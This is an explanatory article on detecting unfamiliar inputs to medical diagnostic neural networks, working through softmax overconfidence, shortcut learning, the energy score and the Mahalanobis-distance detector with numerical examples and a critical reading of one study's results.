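# Out-of-distribution detection for medical deep-learning models: Mahalanobis-distance and Gram-matrix detectors on skin images, lung sounds and motion data

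## Unfamiliar inputs, three diagnostic models and the measures of detection

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising inputs that differ from a machine-learning model's training data. For example, a phone app might use a neural network to sort close-up images of skin lesions into seven diagnoses. If a user misreads the instructions and uploads a portrait of their own face, the network still returns one of the seven. In *Reliable and Trustworthy Machine Learning for Health Using Dataset Shift Detection*, Park, Awadalla and colleagues (2021) gave face photographs to a classifier of this kind, and it labelled every one a vascular lesion.

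A detector is separate software that runs alongside the classifier and gives each input a single score. If the score is above a threshold, the app can withhold the diagnosis, ask for another picture or pass the case to a clinician. Hong, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Out-of-distribution Detection in Medical Image Analysis*, write the rule as G(x) = 1 if s(x) > τ and G(x) = 0 otherwise, where s is the score, τ is the threshold and 1 means "unfamiliar". The hard part is finding a good s and a sensible τ.

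Such a detector does not judge whether a diagnosis is right. If the classifier mistakes an ordinary photograph of a melanoma for a harmless mole, the input is in-distribution but the answer is wrong. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, treat detecting such errors as a separate problem. The detector does not look for disease either. In medical imaging, "anomaly detection" mostly means picking out pathological images from healthy ones, and Hong and colleagues distinguish it from OOD detection because it is itself a diagnostic task.

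### From image to diagnosis

A classifier takes an input and returns one label from a fixed list. A deep neural network classifier is a chain of layers, each computing new numbers from the previous layer's output. These intermediate numbers are the network's features. A convolutional layer, the main building block of all three models below, slides many small filters across the image. Each filter produces a grid of numbers, called a feature channel, with high values where the image matches the filter's pattern and low values elsewhere. A layer with 64 channels, each a 28 × 28 grid, therefore produces 64 × 28 × 28 features.

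The last layer turns features into probabilities. For each class c it computes a raw score z_c, known as a logit, as a weighted sum of the features plus a constant. The softmax function then converts the logits:

P(class c) = exp(z_c) / [exp(z_1) + exp(z_2) + … + exp(z_C)]

The softmax outputs are all positive and add up to 1. If one of seven classes has a logit of 3 and the other six have logits of 0, softmax gives the leading class a probability of 77%. If its logit rises to 5, the probability rises to 96%. The formula has no term for "none of these", so the probabilities of the seven lesion classes add up to 100% even when the picture shows a face.

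### Kinds of unfamiliarity

Most classifiers are built on the assumption that the inputs they receive in use come from the same distribution as the training data. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021) call this the closed-world assumption in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*. The distribution is the joint distribution P(X, Y) of inputs X and labels Y, and it can change in several ways.

In covariate shift, the inputs change but the diagnostic task stays the same. For example, a second clinic might photograph the same kinds of mole with a different dermatoscope (a magnifier with strong lighting that reduces reflections from the skin), which changes the colours and sharpness of the images.

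Label shift is a change in how often each diagnosis occurs, as when a classifier trained on hospital referrals is used in general screening, where melanoma is much rarer. The range of possible inputs stays the same. Each image could have come from the training set, so a detector that scores images one at a time cannot detect the shift. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) also treats label shift this way, but Yang and colleagues use the term as another name for semantic shift, the arrival of new classes.

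An open-set input belongs to none of the model's classes. Park and colleagues give the example of a lung-sound classifier that receives recordings of a disease, such as COVID-19, that emerged after its training data were collected. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues, 2021) describes the usual experimental setup, in which researchers train a model on K of a dataset's N classes and test it on all N.

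Changes of class and changes of appearance can occur separately or together. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats them as independent and criticises OOD benchmarks for not specifying which one they are meant to capture.

Researchers also sort unfamiliar inputs by their distance from the training data. Near-OOD inputs resemble that data in content or style, and far-OOD inputs plainly do not. *OpenMIBOOD* (Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues, 2025), a set of medical benchmarks, uses a classifier that separates Alzheimer's disease from normal ageing on one type of brain MRI. For this classifier, a brain scan with a stroke lesion is near-OOD and an MRI of the heart is far-OOD.

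Researchers disagree about where to draw the line between near and far OOD inputs. Hong and colleagues compare a low-contrast chest X-ray with a chest CT slice, both from patients with a condition that the classifier covers. Both count as covariate shift under the general scheme because the label is unchanged. Yet an X-ray classifier may well handle the low-contrast X-ray, while its output on the CT slice is meaningless. Hong and colleagues therefore add a category, contextual shift, for images that use the wrong imaging method or show the wrong part of the body. Gutbrod and colleagues keep the older scheme but move CT scans of their own MRI patients into near-OOD, because they think it reasonable to expect the classifier to be unreliable on those scans.

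Other papers define near-OOD differently. *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Medical Imaging via Diffusion Trajectories* (2025) uses the term for held-out classes of the same dataset, while *Safeguarding AI in Medical Imaging* (2025) uses it for other datasets that lie closer to the training data. A near-OOD result is therefore hard to interpret or compare with another without the names of the datasets.

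Researchers also disagree about whether a detector should flag covariate shift. Yang and colleagues note that covariate shift is more commonly used to test generalisation, meaning whether the classifier still gives the right answer, while detection is reserved for new classes. Gutbrod and colleagues argue that detecting shifted images can be more useful in medicine, where training data are often scarce or restricted for privacy and it may not be possible to train a classifier that works on every scanner. The choice affects a detector's measured performance, because if covariate-shifted images count as OOD, accepting one counts as a miss even when the classifier's diagnosis was correct.

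### The three models and their eight test sets

Park and colleagues, at the University of Washington, count covariate-shifted data as OOD. They were interested in consumer health apps, where untrained people record the data themselves, and they chose three publicly available models, each for a different kind of signal.

The skin model is a DenseNet-121, a standard image network with 121 layers. Its seven classes are actinic keratoses, basal cell carcinoma, benign keratosis, dermatofibroma, melanoma, melanocytic nevi (moles) and vascular lesions. The lung model is a ResNet-34, another standard image network. Its input is a spectrogram, a picture of sound with time along one axis and frequency along the other, and its four classes are normal, wheeze, crackle, and wheeze with crackle. The Parkinson's model takes signals from an accelerometer, a motion sensor. It has five one-dimensional convolution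 layers, whose filters slide along time, and a single output that separates people with Parkinson's disease from people without it.

| Model and training data | OOD test set | Contents | Shift, as Park and colleagues label it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions: HAM10000, 10,000 dermatoscope images | ISIC 2017 | 2,000 dermatoscope images with benign/malignant labels | Covariate/label |
| Skin lesions | Face | Frontal photographs of 102 adults | Open-set |
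| Skin lesions | CIFAR-10 | Photographs of animals and vehicles in ten classes | Open-set |
| Lung sounds: ICBHI 2017, 6,898 recordings from several microphones and stethoscopes | Stethoscope | 336 recordings from one model of electronic stethoscope | Covariate/label |
| Lung sounds | AudioSet | Sound from YouTube videos | Open-set |
| Parkinson's disease: mPower, 30-second recordings from 3,100 people at rest | Kaggle Parkinson's | Healthy people imitating the movements of patients | Covariate/label |
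| Parkinson's disease | MotionSense | 24 people walking, jogging, sitting and so on | Open-set |
| Parkinson's disease | MHEALTH | 10 people standing, walking, cycling and so on | Open-set |

The team got the lung model already trained from its developers and trained the other two by following their developers' recipes. They tried three detectors on each model, based on Mahalanobis distance, Gram matrices and an "energy" score computed from the logits. They ran every test five times and reported the averages.

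Some of the labels in the last column need careful interpretation. Park and colleagues call ISIC 2017, Stethoscope and Kaggle Parkinson's near-distribution, and they describe ISIC 2017 as an earlier version of HAM10000, which would make the two very similar. They describe the AudioSet sample as breathing, coughing and wheezing when they list the datasets, but as speech, walking and laughter when they discuss the classifier's errors. Coughs are much closer to lung sounds than laughter is, so it is unclear how hard this test was.

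The open-set label fits MotionSense and MHEALTH poorly. By the definitions above, the change in activity during the recording is a covariate shift, though a drastic one. A person who is jogging still either has Parkinson's disease or does not, and the team computed the classifier's accuracy on both sets, which would make no sense for inputs outside its two classes.

### Measuring detection

Suppose a higher score means a more unfamiliar input. Five in-distribution skin images score 1, 2, 3, 4 and 7, and five out-of-distribution images score 5, 6, 8, 9 and 10.

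The detection rate at 95% acceptance is the share of foreign images that score above a threshold set so that at least 95% of the proper images pass. In the example with five proper images, four would be only 80%, so all five must pass, which puts the threshold at 7. Three of the five foreign images, those scoring 8, 9 and 10, lie above it, while those scoring 5 and 6 do not, so the detection rate is 60%.

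Papers call this measure the true negative rate (TNR) at 95% true positive rate (TPR), because they usually count in-distribution inputs as "positive". *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2018), which introduced the Mahalanobis detector, gives the formulas TPR = TP/(TP+FN) and TNR = TN/(FP+TN). TP and FN are the numbers of in-distribution inputs that the detector accepts and rejects, and TN and FP are the numbers of OOD inputs that it rejects and accepts. The appendix of Park and colleagues misprints the TPR formula, with TN in place of FN.

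The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) does not require choosing a threshold. The curve plots TPR against the false positive rate for every possible threshold, and Hendrycks and Gimpel point out that the area under it equals the probability that a random foreign image scores higher than a random proper one. The toy set has 5 × 5 = 25 such pairs. The foreign images at 5 and 6 each score higher than four proper images, and those at 8, 9 and 10 each score higher than all five. The foreign image therefore scores higher in 4 + 4 + 5 + 5 + 5 = 23 of the 25 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 92%. A detector that guessed at random would get 50%.

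The same ten scores give an AUROC of 92% and a detection rate of 60%. Hendrycks and Gimpel offer a rough scale, which they call debatable, on which an AUROC of 90% or more is "excellent". The detector in this example meets that standard but misses two foreign images in five, because one proper image scored 7. If that image had scored 9.5, the detection rate would have dropped to 20%, but the AUROC only to 84%. The detection rate is more useful to somebody who has to run a detector at a fixed threshold, but in a small test it can depend on a few unusual images.

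Detection accuracy is the highest share of correct decisions that any threshold could give. Lee and colleagues compute it as if proper and foreign inputs were equally common. In the toy set, the best threshold is 4, which passes four of the five proper images and catches all five foreign ones, so detection accuracy is (80% + 100%)/2 = 90%. This overstates what a clinic could expect, because finding the best threshold requires the scores of the foreign images, which a clinic does not have in advance. Proper and foreign inputs will also seldom be equally common in a clinic.

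Other papers report the complement of the detection rate. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) uses the false positive rate at 95% TPR, which is the share of foreign images accepted as in-distribution. It would be 40% here, and lower is better. Gutbrod and colleagues instead count OOD inputs as the positives, yet describe their "FPR@95" as the false positive rate when 95% of the in-distribution data are correctly classified. Read literally, those two statements would fix the figure at 5% for every detector. It is therefore worth checking in the code what the 95% refers to before comparing such numbers across papers. The AUROC avoids this problem because it stays the same when the two groups are swapped and the scores change sign.

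### Why add a detector afterwards

The Mahalanobis and Gram detectors are post-hoc, meaning that they work on a trained classifier without changing its weights. Hong and colleagues contrast this with methods that retrain the classifier from scratch and methods that train a separate network to do the detecting. Post-hoc detection suits a diagnostic model already in use, because retraining would produce a new classifier whose accuracy someone must establish again. A post-hoc detector leaves every diagnosis unchanged and only controls whether it is shown.

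Park and colleagues chose their detectors partly for this reason, with regulators, auditors and app platforms in mind as well as developers. They also wanted methods that need no examples of OOD data, since nobody can list in advance everything that users will upload. Post-hoc methods seem to lose little accuracy. Gutbrod and colleagues cite an earlier comparison, by the makers of the OpenOOD benchmark, in which they did no worse than methods with extra training.

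Out-of-distribution detectors are known to struggle with small changes in appearance. In experiments on shifted versions of ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo Labeling for Robust Positive Unlabeled Learning* (2026) found that post-hoc detectors performed close to chance on the mildest covariate shifts. Both the Mahalanobis and the Gram detector also need access to the network's inner layers, which they compare with statistics from in-distribution data, normally the training set, so an auditor who can only send images to an app and read the diagnoses cannot use either one.

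## Why diagnostic models answer confidently on data unlike their training data

Before adding any detector, Park and colleagues measured how often the three classifiers were right. Each was right more often on held-out data from its training source than on data from other sources.

| Model | Accuracy on its own kind of data | Accuracy on other data |
|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions | 92.05% (HAM10000) | 74.00% (ISIC 2017) |
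| Lung sounds | 78.50% (ICBHI 2017) | 2.10% (Stethoscope) |
| Parkinson's disease | 82.01% (mPower) | 26.67% (Kaggle Parkinson's), 45.83% (MotionSense), 10.00% (MHEALTH) |

The Face, CIFAR-10 and AudioSet inputs have no correct diagnosis, so the team could only look at which labels the models assigned. The skin model labelled every face a vascular lesion and the CIFAR-10 animals and vehicles as several kinds of lesion. The lung model labelled speech, walking and laughter as crackles or wheezes. The Parkinson's model classified many recordings of healthy people's everyday activities as Parkinson's disease.

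Some of these accuracies are probably too low for dataset shift alone to explain. Random guessing among four lung-sound classes would be right 25% of the time, whatever the mix of recordings, but the lung model's accuracy was 2.10% on 336 recordings, or about seven correct. The team may have matched the labels of the two datasets incorrectly, or the preprocessing may have made the new recordings so similar that the network assigned them all to the same class, which happened to be rare. Both explanations are guesses, as Park and colleagues do not offer one.

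The Parkinson's figures may come from very few recordings. MotionSense has 24 participants, and its 45.83% accuracy matches 11 correct out of 24. MHEALTH has 10, and its 10.00% matches 1 out of 10. If the team scored one recording per person, one more correct answer would have doubled the MHEALTH accuracy. The Kaggle recordings come from healthy people imitating patients, so it is unclear which answer the team counted as correct. If the team had counted the other answer, the 26.67% accuracy would have been 73.33%.

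The skin result has a smaller problem. ISIC 2017 labels each lesion benign or malignant, but the model chooses among seven diagnoses, and Park and colleagues do not describe how they converted one into the other. All three models probably perform worse on unfamiliar data, but the table does not reliably show how much worse.

### A fixed list of answers

Softmax divides a total probability of 100% among the classes the model was trained on. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 give probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%. Multiplying all three logits by ten raises the first probability to 99.995%, although the order of the classes and the ratios between the logits stay the same. A high probability therefore only means that one logit is well above the others, which can happen with an image of a face as well as with an image of a mole.

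Softmax probabilities also depend only on the differences between logits, not on their overall level. Logits of 102, 101 and 100 give the top class a probability of 67%, as do logits of 2, 1 and 0 or −98, −99 and −100. An image that strongly matches all three classes can therefore get the same probabilities as an image that matches none of them.

Ordinary training does not correct this. Developers adjust the network's weights to raise the probability of the right label for each training image, and every training image has a right label on the list. Because the training set contains no faces, training never penalizes the network for giving a confident answer to one.

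### Confidence far from the training data

Many image networks, including DenseNet-121 and ResNet-34, use a function called ReLU between their layers. It replaces negative numbers with 0 and leaves positive numbers unchanged. As a result, the network divides the space of all possible inputs into a finite number of regions. Within each region, every logit is a weighted sum of the input values plus a constant.

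Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, used this property to prove that such networks can become arbitrarily confident. Their proof multiplies all of an input's values by a growing number α. The scaled input eventually reaches a region where it stays, because there are finitely many regions and a straight line that leaves one never re-enters it. From there on, for almost any input, the gaps between the logits grow steadily with α. If the logits are 2α, α and 0, for example, the leading class has a probability of 67% at α = 1 and 99.995% at α = 10, and this approaches 100% as α increases further. The proof requires only that no two classes have identical weights in that last region, and Hein and colleagues consider it hardly imaginable that a normally trained network would break this condition.

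Hein and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem does not directly apply to images, because pixel values have a maximum, which limits how far an image can be scaled up. They therefore tested a network trained on CIFAR-10 by multiplying images of random noise by larger and larger numbers until the network was 99.9% confident. The median factor was 8.1. They then cut the pixel values back to the permitted range, and the network was still more than 95% confident on 99.9% of the resulting images.

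Ordinary photographs from other datasets had a milder effect. The same network had an average confidence of 94.9% on CIFAR-10 test images, 80.0% on photographs of house numbers and 76.4% on CIFAR-100, a collection of other everyday objects. Confidence was lower on the unfamiliar pictures but still far above the 10% it would be if the network assigned equal probability to all ten classes.

In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found that this fall is part of a pattern. As inputs became less like the training data, predictions tended to drift towards the single constant answer that would work best without any information from the input. For a classifier, that answer gives each class a probability equal to its frequency in the training set. They observed the drift in image and text models on eight datasets, with shifts that included added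 noise and sketches in place of photographs.

Kang and colleagues traced the drift to the network's later layers. A trained layer responds mainly to combinations of features common in the training data. Unfamiliar inputs produce fewer of these combinations, so the signal shrinks from layer to layer, and the output then depends mostly on the constants that each layer adds. In the team's experiments, these constants alone gave roughly the class frequencies.

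These findings are consistent with the theorem, which is about inputs scaled up without limit. Kang and colleagues also report exceptions to the drift, such as adversarial inputs, which are altered to mislead the classifier. The faces in Park and colleagues' test may be another exception. HAM10000 contains far more moles than vascular lesions, so a skin model that fell back on class frequencies should have classified the faces as moles, unless its training gave extra weight to rare classes.

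Even a classifier whose outputs drift towards the class frequencies still returns a diagnosis. Kang and colleagues compared a standard classifier with a network trained to predict rewards, which were +1 for a correct label, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. With ten equally common classes, always naming the same class earns 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5 on average, which is worse than the 0 for abstaining, so a network that falls back on the best constant answer will abstain. The reward network abstained more often as images became less like the training data, while the standard classifier never abstained. A network can thus learn to abstain on unfamiliar inputs, but only if it is trained with that option.

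To fix the overconfidence itself, Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, replaced the network's single set of weights with a probability distribution over weights. The prediction is then an average over many plausible networks, which tend to disagree about unfamiliar inputs. Kristiadi and colleagues found that doing this for only the last layer was enough to fix the problem.

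Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig later qualified their result in *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (2020), which showed that Bayesian networks can remain overconfident very far from the data. Confidence depends roughly on the size of the logits relative to their standard deviation. Both grow in proportion to the distance from the data, so the ratio levels off instead of falling to zero. Their solution adds a term that makes the variance grow with the cube of the distance instead of the square, and it works on Bayesian networks that are already trained.

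Hein and colleagues instead retrained the CIFAR-10 network to give all ten classes equal probability on noise images, which cut its average confidence on noise from 82.5% to 10.0%. Its average confidence on CIFAR-100 photographs stayed at 76.4%. Training on noise therefore did not help with inputs that resembled the real data, which are the harder cases for a clinic.

They also proved that radial basis function networks, an older type whose output depends on the distance to stored training examples, give nearly equal probabilities to all classes for inputs far from the training data. This is one reason to measure distance from the training data, as the Mahalanobis detector does with the network's features.

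### Shortcuts in the training data

A network can also be confident because it has learned the wrong clue, which researchers call a shortcut. Surgeons often mark a suspicious lesion with violet ink, so ink can be more common in photographs of melanomas than in those of harmless moles. A network trained on such photographs can lower its training error by treating ink as a sign of cancer.

*Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (Winkler et al., 2019) tested a melanoma classifier trained on more than 120,000 images and approved as a medical device in Europe. The researchers photographed 107 harmless moles and 23 melanomas without ink, then marked the skin and photographed the same lesions again. Ink reduced the share of harmless moles that the classifier correctly cleared (specificity) from 84.1% to 45.8%, or from 90 moles to 49. The share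 of melanomas that it caught (sensitivity) rose from 95.7% to 100%, a difference of only one melanoma.

Since the lesions were the same, the ink is the obvious explanation for the extra false alarms. Heat maps of the pixels that influenced the result also highlighted the blue markings. Winkler and colleagues suggest that the training set may have had too many marked melanomas.

Cropping the photographs to the lesion raised specificity to 97.2%, compared with 84.1% for unmarked skin. The ink was therefore probably not the only thing outside the lesion that caused false positives, although cropping also makes the lesion fill more of the picture, which could have raised specificity on its own.

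Ink is one of seven types of artifact labelled in *DermArtifactDB*, a set of annotations for public dermatoscope images. The others are hair, dark corners, gel borders, gel bubbles, rulers and coloured patches. *A Study of Artifacts on Melanoma Classification Under Diffusion-Based Perturbations* (Jin and Ghassemi, 2025) examined three public datasets, including HAM10000, the skin model's training set. Melanoma classifiers were more sensitive to changes in ink markings, rulers and patches than to changes in other artifacts. Classifiers trained on whole images also did better than those trained on the lesion alone, so cropping images to the lesion does not necessarily improve a classifier.

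The colour of healthy skin can also be a shortcut. If most of a dataset's pictures of one diagnosis show lighter skin, a network can use the skin around the lesion as evidence for that diagnosis. *CAMEO* (2026) lists skin tone and rulers among the recurring shortcuts in dermatoscope images. Balanced tests on data from the same source do not reveal such shortcuts, because the clue is as reliable there as it was in training. The shortcuts appear as gaps in performance between skin tones, devices and clinics. Sound and motion recordings can contain similar clues, such as the noise of a particular microphone or one patient's way of moving.

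An OOD detector may not catch these errors. A harmless mole with ink around it is an unusual combination, but the training set contains both moles and ink. A detector that measures how unusual the features are may therefore score the picture as normal.

### Differences between clinics

A model can also fail at a new clinic because the equipment is different. *Artificial Intelligence in the Non-Invasive Detection of Melanoma*, a review, lists camera hardware, zoom, focus, lighting and field of view among the differences between skin-image datasets. It describes an experiment on dark corners, the shadows that a round dermatoscope lens leaves at the edge of the picture. Small and medium corners had little effect on the classifier. Large ones significantly lowered its specificity but did not change its AUROC for telling melanomas from moles.

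The unchanged AUROC suggests that the network still ranked the lesions about equally well, but gave many moles higher melanoma scores than before. A threshold chosen on pictures without dark corners would then produce too many false alarms. A clinic could perhaps correct this by choosing a new threshold on its own images, without changing the network.

Label shift between clinics also changes how likely a result is to be correct, even when the images look the same. On Winkler and colleagues' unmarked photographs, the classifier raised 22 correct melanoma alarms and 17 false ones, so 56% of its alarms were right. If it screened 1,000 lesions of which 10 were melanomas, with the same sensitivity and specificity, it would raise about 10 correct alarms and 157 false ones, and only 6% would be right. A network trained where melanoma was common will tend to overestimate the probability of melanoma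 where it is rare.

Rare and unusual lesions add to the difficulty. HealthDay's *Performance of AI Human Readers Compared for Skin Lesion Diagnosis* describes a study of 1,117 cases meant to represent everyday practice, on which a first-generation convolutional network reached 56.7% accuracy. The 652 physicians in the study averaged only 65.9%, so unfamiliar data does not fully explain the network's low score. The image-only version of PanDerm, a newer model, reached 72.2%, and Dermatology Times gives 74.2% for expert dermatologists. Better models can evidently close much of the gap with experts, but PanDerm too had to choose a diagnosis for every case, and more than a quarter of its choices were wrong.

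### Why the output is a poor place to look

The simplest detector flags an input when the classifier's highest softmax probability is low. Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed it as a baseline, and it works to some extent because confidence is often lower on unfamiliar inputs. It fails whenever the classifier is confidently wrong. Hein and colleagues point out that methods working on the classifier's output cannot identify the far-away inputs in their theorem. Temperature scaling, a common correction that divides the logits by a constant before the softmax, does not help either, because the gaps between the logits can grow without limit.

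The last layer of DenseNet-121 turns 1,024 features into seven logits, so many different sets of features produce the same logits. If a face and a mole produce identical logits, no formula that uses only those logits can separate them, even if their features are very different.

The differences that survive this step are mainly those the network learned to use in training to tell the known classes apart. In *COSTARR*, Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues (2025) propose that the small weights a network learns suppress features that would have helped distinguish known from unknown classes. Their detector combines features from before and after this suppression. Both were essential to its performance in their experiments, which supports the idea that the final layer loses useful information.

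A detector that uses the network's inner layers can recover some of this information, but only if the network computed it. *Don't Miss Out on Novelty* (2023) argues that detectors relying only on familiar features consistently miss anomalies whose new features the network captures poorly. For example, if a skin model has no feature for eyes, the detector would have to flag a face as unusual from its colours and textures.

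### The energy score

The energy score tries to get more out of the logits. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, define it as

E(x) = −T · log[exp(z_1/T) + exp(z_2/T) + … + exp(z_C/T)]

where z_1 to z_C are the logits and T is a constant, normally 1. High energy means "unfamiliar". Unlike softmax, the formula takes account of the overall level of the logits. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 have an energy of −2.41, while 102, 101 and 100 have an energy of −102.41, although softmax gives both the same probabilities.

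Liu and colleagues illustrate the advantage of energy scores over softmax confidence with two images given to a network trained on CIFAR-10. The softmax confidence was almost the same for both, at 1.0 for a CIFAR-10 picture and 0.99 for a photograph of a house number. Their energies differed clearly, at −11.19 and −7.11, and the house number had the higher energy, as an image unlike the training data should.

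One argument for using energy to detect unfamiliar images is that training lowers the energy of the training data. Training does raise the logit of the correct class, but it also lowers the others, and its objective depends only on the softmax probabilities. Adding the same number to all of an image's logits leaves those probabilities unchanged but shifts the energy. Two networks could therefore give identical probabilities and still flag different images as unfamiliar. Energy also falls as the largest logit grows, so an input far from the training data that produces a large logit can look more familiar than a real one.

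Park and colleagues tested the energy score with T = 1 and without retraining the classifiers.

| Model | OOD test set | Detection rate at 95% acceptance | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions | Face | 0% | 80.45% |
| Skin lesions | CIFAR-10 | 5.06% | 58.33% |
| Skin lesions | ISIC 2017 | 14.28% | 76.20% |
| Lung sounds | AudioSet | 8.12% | 56.79% |
| Lung sounds | Stethoscope | 7.29% | 60.98% |
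| Parkinson's disease | MotionSense | 0% | 58.71% |
| Parkinson's disease | MHEALTH | 0% | 41.41% |
| Parkinson's disease | Kaggle Parkinson's | 70.00% | 95.91% |

A detector that flagged 5% of inputs at random would accept 95% of in-distribution inputs and catch 5% of out-of-distribution ones. At the same acceptance rate, the energy score caught no more than 5% on CIFAR-10 and less than that on faces, MotionSense and MHEALTH.

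The detection rate for faces was 0%, although the AUROC was fairly good. This can happen if the faces had higher energy than most lesion images but lower energy than the 5% of lesion images with the highest energy. With a lower threshold, the detector would have caught many faces but also rejected many more real lesions.

The detector flagged 70% of the Kaggle Parkinson's recordings, but this may have little to do with their unfamiliarity. The Parkinson's model has a single output logit z, so the energy formula reduces to E = −z. If the team used this form and a high output means Parkinson's disease, the detector would flag the recordings that the classifier scored as most clearly healthy. The other figures fit this explanation. The classifier was wrong on 90% of the MHEALTH recordings, so it presumably classified these healthy people as ill, and their energy was lower than usual. On Kaggle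 Parkinson's, an accuracy of 26.67% would mean that it classified 73.33% of the recordings as healthy, provided that the team counted "Parkinson's" as the right answer. That is close to the 70% flagged, but the explanation remains an inference from the published numbers.

Liu and colleagues had much better results on everyday photographs. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, the energy score detected an average of 67% of OOD images across six datasets, compared with 49% for softmax confidence. For a network trained on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the rates were 26% and 20%.

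Another version of the energy method uses fine-tuning, which trains the finished classifier further. The extra training penalises high energy on in-distribution images and low energy on a large collection of unrelated pictures from the web. This raised the detection rate to 97% for CIFAR-10 and 52% for CIFAR-100. The classifier's error rate hardly changed, going from 5.16% to 4.87% on CIFAR-10 and from 24.04% to 24.58% on CIFAR-100.

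Park and colleagues mention these improvements but tested only the post-hoc version, so their results are not evidence against the fine-tuned one. Fine-tuning requires a suitable collection of outlier images, sounds or movements.

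## Building a Mahalanobis-distance detector

Two inputs can have the same logits but very different features. The detector that Lee and colleagues published in 2018 therefore scores a new input by the Mahalanobis distance between its features and those of the nearest class in the training data. This distance treats a deviation as large if training examples rarely deviate that much in that direction.

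### From features to a score

Lee and colleagues first reduce the number of features by replacing each channel's grid of numbers with its average, so a layer with 64 channels contributes only 64 features. The later steps would be very slow without this. However, averaging discards information about where things are in the image, so a small bright object and a faint glow over the whole image can have the same average.

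The developer then runs the training set through the finished classifier and computes two things for each layer in use:

μ_c = the average of f(x) over the training inputs of class c

Σ = the average of (f(x) − μ_c)(f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ over all training inputs, where c is the input's own class

Here f(x) is the list of averaged features, and μ_c is the mean of those features for class c, such as melanoma or mole. Σ is the covariance matrix, which has a row and a column for every feature. Its diagonal holds each feature's variance, and the other cells hold the covariances, which measure how two features vary together. All classes share one Σ, calculated from each input's deviation from its own class mean, so the difference between the average melanoma and the average mole does not count as spread.

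For a new input, the detector computes

d_c(x) = (f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c)

for every class and takes the smallest value as the score s(x). If the features were uncorrelated, d_c would be the sum of the squared deviations, each divided by that feature's variance. With correlated features, the inverse matrix Σ⁻¹ also raises the score of combinations that break the usual pattern. Strictly speaking, d_c is the squared distance, but squaring does not change the order of the scores. Lee and colleagues put a minus sign in front, so in their code a high value means "familiar".

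The nearest class may differ from the one the classifier predicts. The Parkinson's model has only one output, but its training recordings have two labels, so the method can still compute two class means. The detector is small enough for a phone. For the last 1,024 features of the skin model, it consists of seven means and a table of about a million numbers, and it does not need the training images.

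### An example with two features

Suppose a layer has two features and the classifier has two classes, with means at (0, 0) and (4, 0). Both features have a variance of 1 and their correlation is 0.8, so they usually rise and fall together. For an input that deviates from a class mean by u in the first feature and v in the second, the formula becomes

d = (u² − 1.6uv + v²) / 0.36

The points (1, 1) and (1, −1) are both about 1.41 from the first mean in ordinary distance, but their squared Mahalanobis distances are 0.4/0.36 = 1.1 and 3.6/0.36 = 10. The first is smaller because both features are often high together in this class, while at (1, −1) one is high and the other low. If the features followed a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, 57% of the first class would have a squared distance above 1.1 and only 0.7% would have one above 10.

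A third point, (−4, 4), breaks the pattern much more strongly. Its squared distance is 160 from the first mean and 364 from the second, so its score is 160.

### The link between softmax and Gaussian classes

Lee and colleagues justify the method with a model of how the features are distributed. They suppose that each class forms a Gaussian cloud around its mean μ_c and that all the clouds have the same covariance Σ. The density of class c at features f is then proportional to exp(−d_c/2). By Bayes' rule, the probability of class c given these features is

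P(c | f) = β_c exp(−d_c/2) / [β_1 exp(−d_1/2) + … + β_C exp(−d_C/2)]

where β_c is the frequency of class c. Multiplying out gives

d_c = fᵀΣ⁻¹f − 2μ_cᵀΣ⁻¹f + μ_cᵀΣ⁻¹μ_c

The term fᵀΣ⁻¹f is the same for every class, so it cancels from the fraction. The rest is an ordinary softmax with the logits

z_c = μ_cᵀΣ⁻¹f − ½μ_cᵀΣ⁻¹μ_c + log β_c

The cancelled term grows as the features move away from the data in any direction. It does not help a softmax classifier choose between classes, but a detector needs it.

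If the classes in the example are equally common, the matching softmax has a logit of 0 for the first class and 11.1a − 8.9b − 22.2 for the second at the point (a, b). At (1, −1) it gives the first class a probability of 90%. At (−4, 4) the second logit is −102.2, so the first class gets almost exactly 100%. The classifier is therefore more confident about the point that scores 160 than about the one that scores 10. The energy score also fails to distinguish (−4, 4) from the mean of the first class, (0, 0), because it is practically 0 at both points.

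The derivation shows that Gaussian classes with a shared covariance lead to a softmax, but not that a network trained with a softmax has Gaussian features. Lee and colleagues claim only that it might. As evidence, they classified test images by the nearest class mean and got almost the same accuracy as with the softmax on three datasets. This suggests that the class means are well placed, but it is weaker evidence about how features are distributed far from those means, where the detector has to separate unusual in-distribution inputs from OOD ones.

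### Perturbing the input and combining layers

Lee and colleagues added two refinements. One changes the input slightly before scoring it:

x′ = x − ε · sign(gradient of d_c with respect to x)

where c is the nearest class. The gradient shows, for each pixel, whether making it brighter would raise or lower the distance. The detector shifts every pixel by the small amount ε in whichever direction lowers the distance, then runs the altered image through the network and scores it again.

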